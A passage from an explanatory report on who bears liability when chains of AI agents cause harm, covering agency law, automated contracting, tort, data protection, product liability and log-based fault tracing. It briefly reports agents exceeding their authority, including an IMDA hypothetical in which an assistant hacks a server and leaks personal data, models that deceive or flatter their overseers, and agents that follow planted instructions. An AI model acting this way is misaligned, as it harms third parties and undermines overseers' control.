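He therefore proposes new rules and technical systems to make agents' activity more visible, allocate liability among the people who design, operate and use the agents, and take account of people other than the user.

### No assets, no duties, no consent

Critics of treating AI agents as legal agents often begin by objecting that the programs have no money to cover the losses they cause. If the freelance buyer overspends by 500 euros, the company can try to recover the sum from him, but it can't recover it from an AI purchasing agent. A legislature could give programs their own assets, but the philosopher Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt quotes, argues that a program designed to care about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for somebody else. Preventing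 such conflicts is one of the main purposes of agency law.

A related problem is the lack of an enforceable duty. A court can order a person to account for what he did, but a program has no reason to fear the order. The law does impose duties on companies, which can't go to prison either, but a company has managers and owners who feel the loss when it pays a fine. Some duties, however, don't depend on fear. A legal agent's duty to stay within his authority has a technical counterpart in the narrowed tokens described earlier, which let a service refuse a forbidden request whether or not the program respects the limit, but his duty of loyalty has no such counterpart.

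Agency requires both sides to agree, and Gabison and Xian (2025) argue in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that current AI agents cannot form a genuine relationship of this kind. This is a good reason not to impose a legal agent's duties on software. Consent matters less for apparent authority, which rests on what the principal did and what the outsider reasonably believed. A court could apply that reasoning to an AI agent's orders without deciding whether the program had consented.

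The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, also quoted by Kolt, raises a more serious difficulty. A principal isn't liable for acts beyond a legal agent's actual or apparent authority. If AI agents were legal agents, a company could argue that its agent had exceeded its authority, and the injured party could then bring a claim only against the program. Apparent authority would protect a seller that had relied on the company's conduct, but not someone who had never dealt with the company. Treating the program as the company's tool removes this defence. Chopra and White's continuum would restore it for the most autonomous agents, whose actions are the hardest to foresee.

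These objections are strong reasons not to apply agency law directly to software. They weaken Kolt's argument much less, because he makes several of them himself.

### Choosing and supervising agents that choose agents

Even if the software owes no duties, the people who use it do. Gabison and Xian examine how existing American law might apply to these users. A principal is liable for negligent selection if she fails to take reasonable care in choosing an agent and someone else is harmed as a result, and for negligent supervision if the harm results from her failure to take reasonable care in overseeing the agent.

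Gabison and Xian expect the emphasis to move from selection to supervision as the chain grows. The company chose the manager's assistant, so a court could examine how carefully it did so. But the assistant chose the charting agent, and perhaps nobody at the company had heard of it. They think a choice of this kind is more likely to count as a failure of supervision. The company would have to show, for instance, that it had set reasonable limits on which outside agents the assistant could use. How much supervision a court would require depends on the context.

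Passing on information creates a separate risk. A human assistant would probably realise that the suppliers' prices are too sensitive to send to an outside firm, but an AI agent may not unless somebody tells it. Gabison and Xian add that models sometimes flatter or deceive the people who oversee them, so a company could supervise its agents diligently and still be misled.

Their analysis has no decided cases about chains of AI agents to rely on. It extrapolates from laboratory findings and hypothetical examples, and it assumes that the principal has enough control to answer for an agent's wrongs as an employer does for an employee's. They also note that providers may resist liability for uses they can't foresee, and suggest that providers and users divide the risk by contract once legislators and courts have clarified the starting point. (The next section covers compensation, including claims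 against manufacturers.)

### How software can make a contract

An AI agent can place a valid order without being an agent in the legal sense. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute for the US states, allows a contract to be formed through the interaction of programs, even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did.

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It has no force until a country enacts it. The official edition (UNCITRAL, 2025) includes a guide for legislators. Under Article 5, a court may not reject a contract merely because no person reviewed or intervened in the steps that formed it.

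Under Article 7, any procedure the parties have agreed on determines whose action an automated order is. Otherwise, it is the action of the person who uses the system to place orders. The guide lists factors that can identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. For the credit report, these all point to the company rather than the provider of the language model. The user doesn't need to know about the individual steps, so it doesn't matter that the order came from a sub-agent nobody at the company had heard of.

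The Model Law does not replace agency law, and both may apply to the order at 12:05. If the company counts as the user of the purchasing agent, the order is the company's own act even though the manager's authority was withdrawn. If the manager counts as the user, Article 7 attributes the order to her. Agency law then determines whether she could still bind the company, and the earlier table applies with the manager in the buyer's place. She knew of the withdrawal at noon, so under the Restatement the company has to pay only if she still had apparent authority. Under the Indian Act it has to pay because the bureau hadn't heard of the withdrawal.

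A token could affect that decision. The bureau may have relied on a credential from the company's authorization server, and by issuing it the company arguably indicated that the order was authorised. If the bureau's system received a revocation notice at noon, or should have checked for one, its belief at 12:05 would be harder to call reasonable. The legal outcome may therefore depend partly on how quickly a revocation reaches other services.

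### Orders that nobody intended

In Wu and colleagues' example, a traveller named Alice asked for a flight under $250 and got one for $263. Article 7 of the Model Law attributes an action to the user even if its outcome was unexpected. The guide to the Model Law starts from the principle that a business using an automated system in its trade bears the risk of what the system produces.

Article 8 makes an exception, which countries can leave out when they enact the law and which the parties can exclude by agreement. The other party may not rely on an action if two conditions are both met:

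1. The user could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

Suppose the purchasing agent orders 400 copies of a credit report when the assistant wanted one. The company could hardly have expected this, and the bureau should have realized that no customer needs 400 identical reports. Both conditions are probably met, so the bureau couldn't insist on payment. If the agent instead buys a yearly subscription for 1,500 euros, the bureau has no reason to suspect a mistake, so the second condition fails and Article 8 doesn't release the company. Alice's $13 overspend would probably fail both conditions, since extra taxes and fees are easy to expect and the airline didn't know her budget.

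The guide applies Article 8 to program errors and to interference by outsiders, which would seem to include planted instructions. If a stranger's hidden text causes the purchasing agent to order the subscription, the bureau can still rely on the order unless it should have noticed the problem. If the bureau planted the text itself, it knew the company didn't expect the order, and Article 8 could release the company.

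Agency law between people reaches similar results in several respects. Under section 2.06 of the Restatement, if the seller doesn't know that a principal exists, the principal can't escape a contract by relying on private instructions that gave the legal agent less authority than he would normally appear to have. In India, sections 227 and 228 cover legal agents who exceed their authority. The principal is not bound if the excess can't be separated from the rest.

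A spending limit in an agent's prompt resembles a private instruction, because the seller never sees it. Some of the token formats described earlier would make the limit visible. If the purchasing agent's token contains a limit of 1,000 euros and the bureau reads it, the bureau can't reasonably believe the agent may spend 1,500. A limit in a token can therefore help the company in a legal dispute even if the bureau's software fails to enforce it.

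It is less clear what a company knows when only its software, rather than a human legal agent, has the information. The Model Law has no rule on how to judge a party's state of mind when it contracts through software, so judges will have to decide whether a company "knew" of a warning that only its data agent had read. A rule was considered during drafting but left out. One suggestion was to look at how the system was programmed and the circumstances in which the party put it to use.

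Companies can settle some of these questions in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) proposes standard clauses for the European Law Institute, which has not approved the May 2026 working draft. Article 7 of the Model Law gives priority to procedures the parties have agreed on, so the company and the bureau could agree, for example, that orders placed more than one minute after the company sends a revocation notice do not count as the company's. The suppliers whose prices might leak have no such agreement with the charting agent's operator, and the Model Law covers only contracts, so it would not determine whom they could sue.

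## Who pays when a sub-agent causes harm?

In the invoice example, suppose the data agent sends the charting company's agent the suppliers' bank details along with the figures, although the chart needs only the figures. The charting agent then publishes the whole file with the chart. Fraudsters use the details to pose as the suppliers' banks and persuade the suppliers to transfer 90,000 euros. Nobody finds the fraudsters, so the suppliers try to recover the money from someone else.

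Many of their claims would fall under tort law, which compensates people for wrongs even when they have no contract with the wrongdoer. The most common tort is negligence. A claimant has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty to take care, failed in that duty and so caused her loss. The suppliers could consider five defendants:

| Possible payer | Legal basis | What the suppliers must prove | Main defence |
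|---|---|---|---|
| The manager | Negligence | She used the assistant carelessly, and this led to the leak | She used an approved tool in the approved way |
| Her employer | Contract with the suppliers; negligence; data-protection law | It broke a promise of confidentiality, or took too little care over its agents | An independent company caused the leak |
| The provider of the assistant | Negligence; product liability | Careless design or a defect led to the leak | The employer chose the permissions; product liability doesn't cover this kind of loss |
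| The charting company | Negligence; data-protection law | It failed to secure the data it received | It owed strangers no duty to prevent a purely financial loss |
| The model developer | Negligence; product liability | Careless training or a defect in the model led to the leak | It couldn't foresee this use |

All five could also argue that the suppliers should have been more suspicious of the callers, which may reduce the compensation. The others could also use the charting company's defence. English courts and many American ones often refuse negligence claims for money lost without any injury or damage to property, unless the defendant had taken on some responsibility towards the claimant.

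### What the employer promised its suppliers

The suppliers' best claim may therefore be under their contract with the employer. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that contracts often settle who bears a loss from AI, and that cases without a contract are harder. If the employer promised to keep the suppliers' bank details confidential, the suppliers have to prove the promise, the breach and the loss, but usually not carelessness. Having passed the data to a subcontractor is generally no defence, unless the employer promised only to take reasonable care.

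The manager herself is unlikely to pay, because an employer is normally liable for its staff's negligence at work and has more money than they do. Someone who uses an agent on his own account has no employer to absorb the loss. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts a case that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. For a user in his position, the consequences of refusing to pay can matter more than whether a court would have made him pay.

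### Choosing, limiting and supervising

If the suppliers have no useful contract, they have to show that the employer was careless. They could start with how the employer chose the charting company, for instance whether anyone checked the company's security before the assistant could send it data. If the assistant chose the company, the claim would more likely be about how the employer supervised the assistant.

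The employer's position looks weakest on the limits it set for the data agent. The charting agent needed only dates and amounts, and the token formats described earlier could have withheld every other field. A court that learned this might well find it unreasonable to give the data agent every field in every invoice and let it send them anywhere.

How closely an agent should be supervised depends on the stakes. Gabison and Xian compare an agent that designs a public library and orders the building materials with one that books a holiday, and conclude that the first needs closer supervision. Guidance from regulators can also help a court decide how much care was reasonable. FINRA, which oversees American securities brokers, has told firms to develop procedures for AI agents that may act beyond the user's intended scope, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026).

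Even a careless defendant pays only for harm of a kind that it could have foreseen. This test is hard to apply to agents. *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, an article in The Business Times, shows why with an example from a discussion paper by IMDA, Singapore's technology regulator. An AI assistant has to sign its user up for a class at midnight, but the server that holds her data is down for maintenance. The assistant hacks the server and leaks other people's personal information. Nobody predicted the hack, but courts require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, so a leak by an agent that handles confidential files would probably meet the test.

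Yao accepts that failures of this kind are foreseeable in general, and that this can establish a duty of care. But foreseeability doesn't determine how to divide fault between the user and the developer, since both could have foreseen the same general risk.

An agent may also leak data even though everyone was careful. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to outsiders. Under a pure negligence rule, the suppliers would bear the loss from such a leak. Gabison and Xian expect some courts to soften the rule where a system is too opaque for the victim to explain what went wrong. A court may infer carelessness from the accident itself, which comes close to liability without fault.

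### An employer's liability for others' acts

Under vicarious liability, an employer can be liable for an employee's wrong even if it did nothing wrong itself. If a clerk at the charting company had published the bank details by mistake, the company would have to pay the suppliers once they proved that the clerk was negligent and was doing his job at the time.

When a clerk commits a tort, his employer takes over his liability, but an AI agent in the clerk's place has no liability to take over. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, started from this point in the draft of its 2026 statement on AI. As Shoosmiths, another law firm, summarises the premise, AI has no legal personality, so liability for its harms must attach to a legal person.

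The limits of the doctrine also fit software poorly. Courts distinguish a detour, where an employee strays slightly from his task, from a frolic, where he pursues his own business. The employer is liable for a detour but not for a frolic. Yao applies this distinction to agents that change their own intermediate goals without checking with the user, and proposes combining it with strict product liability. A driver who takes the company van to visit a friend is clearly serving himself, but an agent has no private life, so a court can't recognise a frolic in the same way. The charting agent, for example, may have published the file because it misread "share the chart", which would be a mistake in doing its task rather than a frolic.

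The charting company isn't the employer's "employee" either, because it is an independent business, and hiring a contractor doesn't normally create vicarious liability. Courts look at how much control the customer had over the work, and A2A hides the charting agent's tools and plan from the employer. An exception covers duties so important that the law doesn't let anyone discharge them by hiring a contractor. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the Taskforce said more about these "non-delegable" duties in its final statement than in its draft. If a court found that the employer owed such a duty, choosing a good charting company would be no defence.

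### Controllers and processors

Any suppliers who are sole traders have a further claim under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, because their bank details are personal data. The regulation covers financial loss and so avoids the main obstacle in negligence. Corporate suppliers can't use it for their own account details.

Under the Regulation, the controller decides why and how to use personal data, and the processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. Here the employer is the controller. The charting company is a processor if it only draws charts to order, but becomes a controller if it uses the data for its own purposes. A controller is liable for damage from unlawful processing unless it proves that it was in no way responsible. A processor is liable only if it broke a duty the Regulation places on processors or ignored the controller's lawful instructions.

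These rules come closer to a law of sub-agents than anything else in force. A processor needs the controller's written authorisation before it brings in another processor, must impose the same data-protection duties on it, and stays fully liable to the controller if the second processor fails to meet them. If the charting company's agent passed the file to another company's agent, the charting company could not redirect the employer's complaint to that company. The rules apply to the companies even when a program chose the recipient. In India, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reads the data-protection statute as making the deployer responsible for all the personal data that its agents process.

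### Product liability from December 2026

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on product liability makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they took every care. It counts software as a product, and Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) adds that this includes cloud services. The company that supplies the assistant is therefore a manufacturer. The Directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date that a correction in May changed from 9 December.

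The suppliers, however, cannot recover their 90,000 euros under the Directive. Only natural persons can claim, which excludes every supplier that is a company. Sole traders can claim, but not for this type of loss. The Directive covers death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. A leak leaves the data intact, and financial loss is covered only if it results from one of these kinds of damage.

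The result changes if the agent deletes data. A sole trader who lost family photographs because of a defective agent could claim the cost of restoring them. It is less clear whether he could do so if the same folder also held his business accounts. The Directive excludes property only if its owner uses it exclusively for work, but its wording on data is stricter, covering only data "not used for professional purposes".

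Where the Directive applies, the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider the foreseeable effect of other products used with it, which for an assistant would include the agents it delegates to. They must presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds relevant evidence it must disclose. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions.

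According to the recitals, the explanatory preamble published by the Council of the EU, a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. It can't avoid liability by blaming a defect on a later software update under its control, and a third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce what it owes the victim.

A directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries were late in passing theirs. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in August that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished their laws, twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. More may have finished in the autumn, but on 4 December Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had still not published a draft. In a country that misses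 the deadline, a claimant generally can't enforce the Directive directly against a private company. Courts there still apply the old national rules, interpreting them in line with the Directive as far as their wording allows.

The old rules also continue to apply to products already on the market. An assistant released in November 2026 stays under them until its provider changes it substantially. According to the recitals, a substantial change through an update or continuous learning counts as placing a new product on the market.

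A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. The European Commission proposed it in 2022, announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so later that year (Ganado Advocates, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, 2026). The suppliers' negligence claims therefore depend on national law, including national rules of proof.

The United Kingdom is considering a similar change to product liability. In October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, proposed treating software and AI systems as products. Its consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish its final report late that year. In the United States, as Gabison and Xian explain, liability depends largely on whether a court treats an agent as a product, which usually means strict liability, or as a service,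 which usually means liability for negligence. Courts decide this on the facts of each case.

### The developer of the model

A language model inside an assistant is like a component in a machine. Under the Directive, a victim with a qualifying injury can claim compensation from the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the whole product. The component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect resulted from the design of the whole product or from the product manufacturer's instructions. For example, if the assistant's provider removed a confirmation step that the model developer had recommended, the developer could cite that decision in its defence.

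English law appears to favour the developer further. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports the Taskforce's view that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the chain. The statement is not law, but English judges have adopted earlier ones on cryptoassets and smart contracts. A developer would struggle to argue that it couldn't foresee a model following planted instructions or trusting other agents too readily, because researchers have published many experiments showing these failures. It would have a stronger argument that it couldn't foresee a particular customer giving an agent access to bank details that the task didn't require.

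Article 25 of the EU AI Act also covers supply chains, but it assigns regulatory duties rather than compensation. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, modifies one substantially, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then cooperate and supply the necessary information, unless it had ruled out such a change. Suppliers of components for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs, with an exception for some free and open-source components.

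An assistant that charts invoices probably isn't high-risk under the EU AI Act. If the employer used it to rank job applicants, Article 25 could make the employer its provider once the Act's high-risk rules apply. The article could then affect compensation indirectly, because under the Product Liability Directive a court presumes a product is defective if it doesn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage in question.

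### "The AI did it on its own"

California's AB 316 bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, leaves other defences in place, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The charting company could therefore still argue that the employer should never have sent the bank details, though not that its agent had acted alone. As Yao points out, the statute rules out one defence but does not determine who pays.

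Air Canada had tried a similar argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. When he claimed it, the airline refused and blamed the chatbot, as if it were a separate legal entity. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and awarded Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars.

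The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and its decisions don't bind other courts. PYMNTS overstates the ruling by treating it as establishing that companies are liable for what their AI systems say. Moffatt was a customer who relied on the airline's own website, so the case didn't concern strangers, actions taken through tools, or a second company's agent.

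*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, concerns the supplier rather than the deployer. Derek Mobley alleged that Workday's screening software rejected him for more than a hundred jobs because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024 the court let his main claims proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had delegated to it their traditional task of rejecting candidates. In May 2025 it allowed him to notify other applicants aged 40 and over so they could join the age claim.

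The court did not find in either order that the software had discriminated. It applied the term "agent" to Workday the company, under anti-discrimination statutes that define an employer to include its agents. The case therefore supports the idea that a provider can be directly liable for a function it takes over from its customers, but those statutes would not help suppliers who lost money through a leak.

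In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), the court rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business. Like *Moffatt*, the case concerned a system's statements. Courts don't appear to have ruled yet on harm that passed from one company's agent to another's.

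A white paper by Daniel Gervais and John Nay at Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics explains why the argument from autonomy keeps failing. Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* summarises their point that courts can attribute conduct to somebody without first deciding whether the machine is a legal person. The law has long attributed intentions to companies, even though they have no minds.

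### Recovering everything from one defendant

Suppose a court finds three of the five at fault and assigns 60% of the fault to the charting company, 30% to the employer and 10% to the assistant's provider. Under several liability, each owes the suppliers only its own share of the 90,000 euros. If liability is joint and several, each owes the full amount until the suppliers have been paid, so the suppliers can collect everything from the employer, which must then try to recover the others' shares.

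Countries differ on when joint liability applies. The Product Liability Directive and the General Data Protection Regulation both provide for it, within limits. Gabison and Xian expect it to appeal to US courts in cases with several agents, because otherwise experts would argue at length over how much each agent contributed. They add that if harmful interactions between agents became common enough, courts might treat the use of such systems as a risky activity subject to strict liability.

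The choice matters most when somebody can't pay. If the charting company is insolvent, has no insurance and pays nothing, the losses fall as follows:

| Rule | Employer bears | Provider bears | Suppliers bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | 27,000 euros | 9,000 euros | 54,000 euros |
| Joint liability; the employer pays first | 81,000 euros | 9,000 euros | Nothing |
| Joint liability; the solvent parties share the missing part | 67,500 euros | 22,500 euros | Nothing |

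In the last row, the employer and the provider split the missing 54,000 euros three to one, the same ratio as their own shares. German law has a rule of this kind.

Joint liability protects the suppliers, but a company with 30% of the fault can end up paying 90% of the damages. An employer should therefore care about the finances of every company its agents can reach, including companies that an agent picked without telling anyone. The suppliers' last resort would be a public or industry fund. The Directive allows, but does not require, countries to set up such funds for victims whose defendants are insolvent or no longer exist, and a fund limited to victims the Directive covers would not help these suppliers.

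### How contracts and insurance move the loss

Companies can agree in advance which of them will bear a loss. Software providers commonly cap their liability to a customer at the fees paid over some period. If the cap is twelve months' fees and the employer pays 500 euros a month for the assistant, it can recover at most 6,000 euros from the provider, even though the court put the provider's share at 9,000. Many contracts also exclude lost profits, or make the customer responsible for everything an agent does under the customer's login.

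An indemnity is a promise to reimburse somebody else's loss. The employer might have required one from the charting company for any leak. That would entitle it to the full 90,000 euros instead of 54,000, but it couldn't collect the full amount from an insolvent company. The employer might also have promised to indemnify the provider against claims arising from the employer's use of the assistant. If a supplier then won such a claim against the provider, the employer would have to reimburse the provider.

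None of these clauses normally binds the suppliers, who never agreed to them. The European Union's Directive goes further and prohibits any contract term that limits liability to an injured person. It does let a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product waive its right to recover from that company any damages it pays to victims. This could matter to small companies that make agents, although victims can still sue them.

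Insurance often determines whether a judgment gets paid. An ordinary business liability policy mainly covers injury and property damage, so the 90,000 euros would more likely fall under a policy for cyber incidents or professional errors. Some insurers now exclude AI, while others sell specific cover for it. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. In May 2025, Lloyd's of London launched policies through the startup Armilla that pay for court claims from customers or third parties harmed by an underperforming AI product. An employer with several policies may still lack cover if one excludes AI and another excludes losses caused by a contractor.

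*Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic model of how platforms should treat users' agents, suggests that regulators could require providers of high-risk agents to have insurance or post a bond before they are certified. In the example, a bond from the charting company would have been worth more to the employer than the indemnity.

### When an agent spends money

Payments have their own rules for deciding who bears a loss. The suppliers were deceived, but they made the transfers themselves, so rules that require banks to refund unauthorised payments may not help them.

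A customer who lets an agent pay for things may still not want a particular purchase. Under American rules for consumer accounts, a payment doesn't count as unauthorised if it was made by someone to whom the customer gave her card or password, unless she had already told the bank that this person may no longer use it. Suppose Alice, the traveller with the $250 budget, gives a booking company her debit card details and later orders its agent to stop. If the agent buys a ticket anyway, the bank can argue that the payment was authorised because she never told the bank that she had withdrawn permission. The rule refers to a person, so it is unsettled whether it covers a program that no company operates for her. She is safest if she notifies the bank as well as the agent.

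Card networks add dispute rules that make either the shop or the bank that issued the card bear the loss from a contested purchase. Which one pays often depends on who verified the buyer. Agents complicate this because a successful check may prove only that Alice once approved the agent. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, addresses this problem with signed "mandates" that record what the user authorised, such as an economy ticket for less than $250. A mandate is good evidence in a dispute, but the network's rules and the law still determine who pays.

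### Should deployers or providers pay?

The case for making the deployer pay rests on control. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that an AI agent can't owe anyone a duty, so someone else must, and that a deployer usually keeps the power to configure, restrict and stop its agents. The employer decided which data the data agent could read and where it could send them. The employer also gains from the work, and the suppliers know who it is, though they may not know who is further down the chain. Providers add that they can't price a risk that depends on what thousands of customers do with the same product.

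However, many deployers can't inspect or change the software they use. One principle in the economics of law is to place liability on whoever can prevent the accident most cheaply. Gabison and Xian note that this is often the provider, because users may be unable to recognise or fix a defect. A provider can also correct a dangerous default once for all its customers. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reviews proposals to make developers pay through product liability, or by surrendering profits made unjustly at others' expense. But if strict liability makes a provider pay regardless of what the customer did, the customer has less reason to keep bank details away from a charting agent.

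Liability could also depend on the kind of failure. Under the scheme in *Delegation Rights*, the agent's provider is liable for actions outside the agent's scope and for ignoring a revocation, the platform for its own careless security, and the account holder for fraudulent instructions or for knowingly overriding a required warning. This gives each party a reason to fix what it controls. But the suppliers would have to find out which kind of failure had occurred before they knew whom to sue, and the companies they would be suing hold the evidence. Singapore's IMDA convened lawyers from government, universities, private practice and industry in spring 2026, and still calls it an open question whether accountability rules need to change as agents become less predictable.

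Joint liability for every company at fault seems the best of these options for outsiders such as the suppliers, who couldn't have inspected the chain. The companies in the chain can use contracts and insurance to spread the loss among themselves. Holding only the company at the top liable would give the others little reason to improve, an objection Gabison and Xian also make to holding only the orchestrator liable. The case for joint liability is weaker between businesses that negotiated with each other, since they could have set a price for the risk in advance. Joint liability also leaves the solvent companies to argue over their shares, and a small employer may not survive paying 90,000 euros while it waits for the others to contribute.

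## How can fault be traced to one link in the chain?

If the employer has paid the suppliers in full, it needs evidence of what the other companies' agents did before it can recover their shares. An investigator has to establish four things about each agent in the chain:

- which permissions it held, and who had granted them;
- which instructions and data it received, and what the hand-off left out;
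- what it did, and what followed;
- whether a revocation had reached the agent, or the service it used, by the time it acted.

*SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, requires similar information in every log entry and also distinguishes the agent that planned an action from the one that carried it out. The distinction matters if the data agent sent the suppliers' bank details because it was following the assistant's plan.

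It can be hard to tell whether a request came before or after a revocation. Suppose the authorization server's log records a revocation at 12:00:01 and the accounting system's log records a request from the data agent at 12:00:04. If the two clocks can differ by five seconds, nobody can tell from these entries which came first. Bucci and Lu consider such races unavoidable. They want organisations to decide in advance whether an action caught in a race may finish, and how to record the outcome.

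### How shared accounts and separate logs lose the evidence

If the data agent uses a company-wide account, the accounting system's log doesn't show which of its requests were for the audit and which were for the manager's report, work that should have stopped at noon. The investigator could try to match each request to an entry in the data agent's own log, but would have to guess if the agent worked on both tasks in the same minute.

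Separate accounts don't solve the problem if every party keeps its own log. Surapani and colleagues point out that the user who asks for a task, the agent that chooses an action, the program that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be distinct. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives an example in which agent A delegates a task to agent B, and B uses an outside company's add-on to fetch sensitive data. The log records B's request, but not that A started the task or that B picked the add-on while it was working. An investigator with only this log would probably blame B.

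*Auditable Agents* proposes measuring the share of actions for which an organisation can recover the whole chain. An organisation that can trace 150 of 200 logged actions back to a person would score 75%. Organisations usually discover a missing link only after an incident, but they could run this check beforehand.

*Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026) compared how well agents at fault could be identified from agent systems' ordinary logs and from records that connect events across agents. The score reaches 100% only if an investigation names every responsible agent and no others. In one setting, the ordinary logs scored 0% in all five groups of tests, while the connected records scored 83.3–100%. In another, the ordinary logs scored between 11.1% and 26.7%. The connected records linked the permission for a task to the agent that actually received the data, the first use of that data and the resulting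 harm. Because the project tested its own record format, the results are better evidence that ordinary logs lack information needed to trace fault than that this format is the best way to supply it.

### What a signed delegation record adds

The chained tokens described earlier can also serve as evidence if somebody keeps them. A signed delegation record lists who granted which permissions to which agent and when they expire. It could show whether the assistant gave the data agent access to the bank details or the data agent obtained them some other way. Without such a record, Bucci and Lu note, an organisation may know that an action happened but not whether it was consistent with the grant.

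A signature also makes it hard for the grantor to deny the grant later, a property called non-repudiation. The strength of this property depends on how the organisation manages its signing keys as well as on the cryptography. If five administrators share a key, a valid signature proves only that someone with access to the key made the grant.

The record cannot show that the instruction was sensible. Even if every signature in the chain is valid, an agent may have passed on permission to read every field of every invoice when the chart needs only dates and amounts.

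A signature also doesn't prove that the manager understood what she approved. She may have clicked "allow" on a request for `invoices:read` without knowing that the invoices contained bank details. The record would be stronger evidence if it included the screen she saw, but she may still not have read it.

A record of permissions leaves out most of what the agents told one another. If the manager said "figures only" and the assistant dropped those words, the investigator needs the messages as well as the record of permissions. A summary of the messages may not be enough. *SARC* warns that a log which reduces several agents' work to "the agent decided X" no longer shows whether somebody delegated the decision or the agent made it alone.

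### Can a language model find the faulty step?

People can trace a fault through a complete log by hand, but it takes time. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do it instead. Their Who&When dataset contains 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours marking the responsible agent and the step where it made the "decisive error", meaning one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If several errors qualified, the experts chose the earliest.

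Zhang and colleagues mainly used GPT-4o as the judge. It read each log all at once, read it one step at a time, or repeatedly chose the half it thought contained the error. Reading the whole log worked best for naming the agent at fault, with 53.5% accuracy. Reading step by step worked best for finding the exact step, with 14.2% accuracy. Random guessing, averaged the same way, finds about 12% of the steps.

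Newer models do much better on the same logs. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested Claude Opus 5 both with the plain method and with a new one. In the new method, an agent first turns the log into a graph that links a step to later steps which reused its output. A second agent starts from a suspicious step and moves the blame back along a link only if the log confirms that the error came that way. None of the judges in this table knew the correct answer to the failed task:

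| Judge | Short logs: step | Short logs: agent | Long logs: step | Long logs: agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 29.1% | 4.2% | 12.0% |
| GPT-4o, whole log | 13.5% | 51.1% | 3.5% | 53.4% |
| Opus 5, whole log | 46.4% | 67.2% | 22.4% | 50.0% |
| Opus 5, graph | 55.2% | 71.2% | 29.3% | 63.8% |

The short logs have at most ten steps and the long ones up to 130. Logs from a real delegation chain would probably be more like the long ones, where the best judge still picks the wrong step about seven times in ten. Bakish and colleagues list two earlier methods with the same 29.3% accuracy, one of which used GPT-4o, so a newer model hasn't yet raised the best result on long logs.

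*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports somewhat higher figures for long logs, up to 39.3% with Claude Opus 4.8. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 63 short and 28 long logs, about half the dataset, in which case one more correct answer would raise the result for long logs by 3.6 points.

Zheng and colleagues got their main result on smaller models, by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to find the faulty step from a model's internal activity. On short logs, the probe found 47.6% of the faulty steps from the activity of Qwen 7B, while the best prompt found 14.3% from the model's answers. They conclude that a model's internal activity often shows which step failed even when its answers don't. However, they trained the probe on logs with the correct steps marked, so it may partly have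 learned where errors tend to occur in this dataset.

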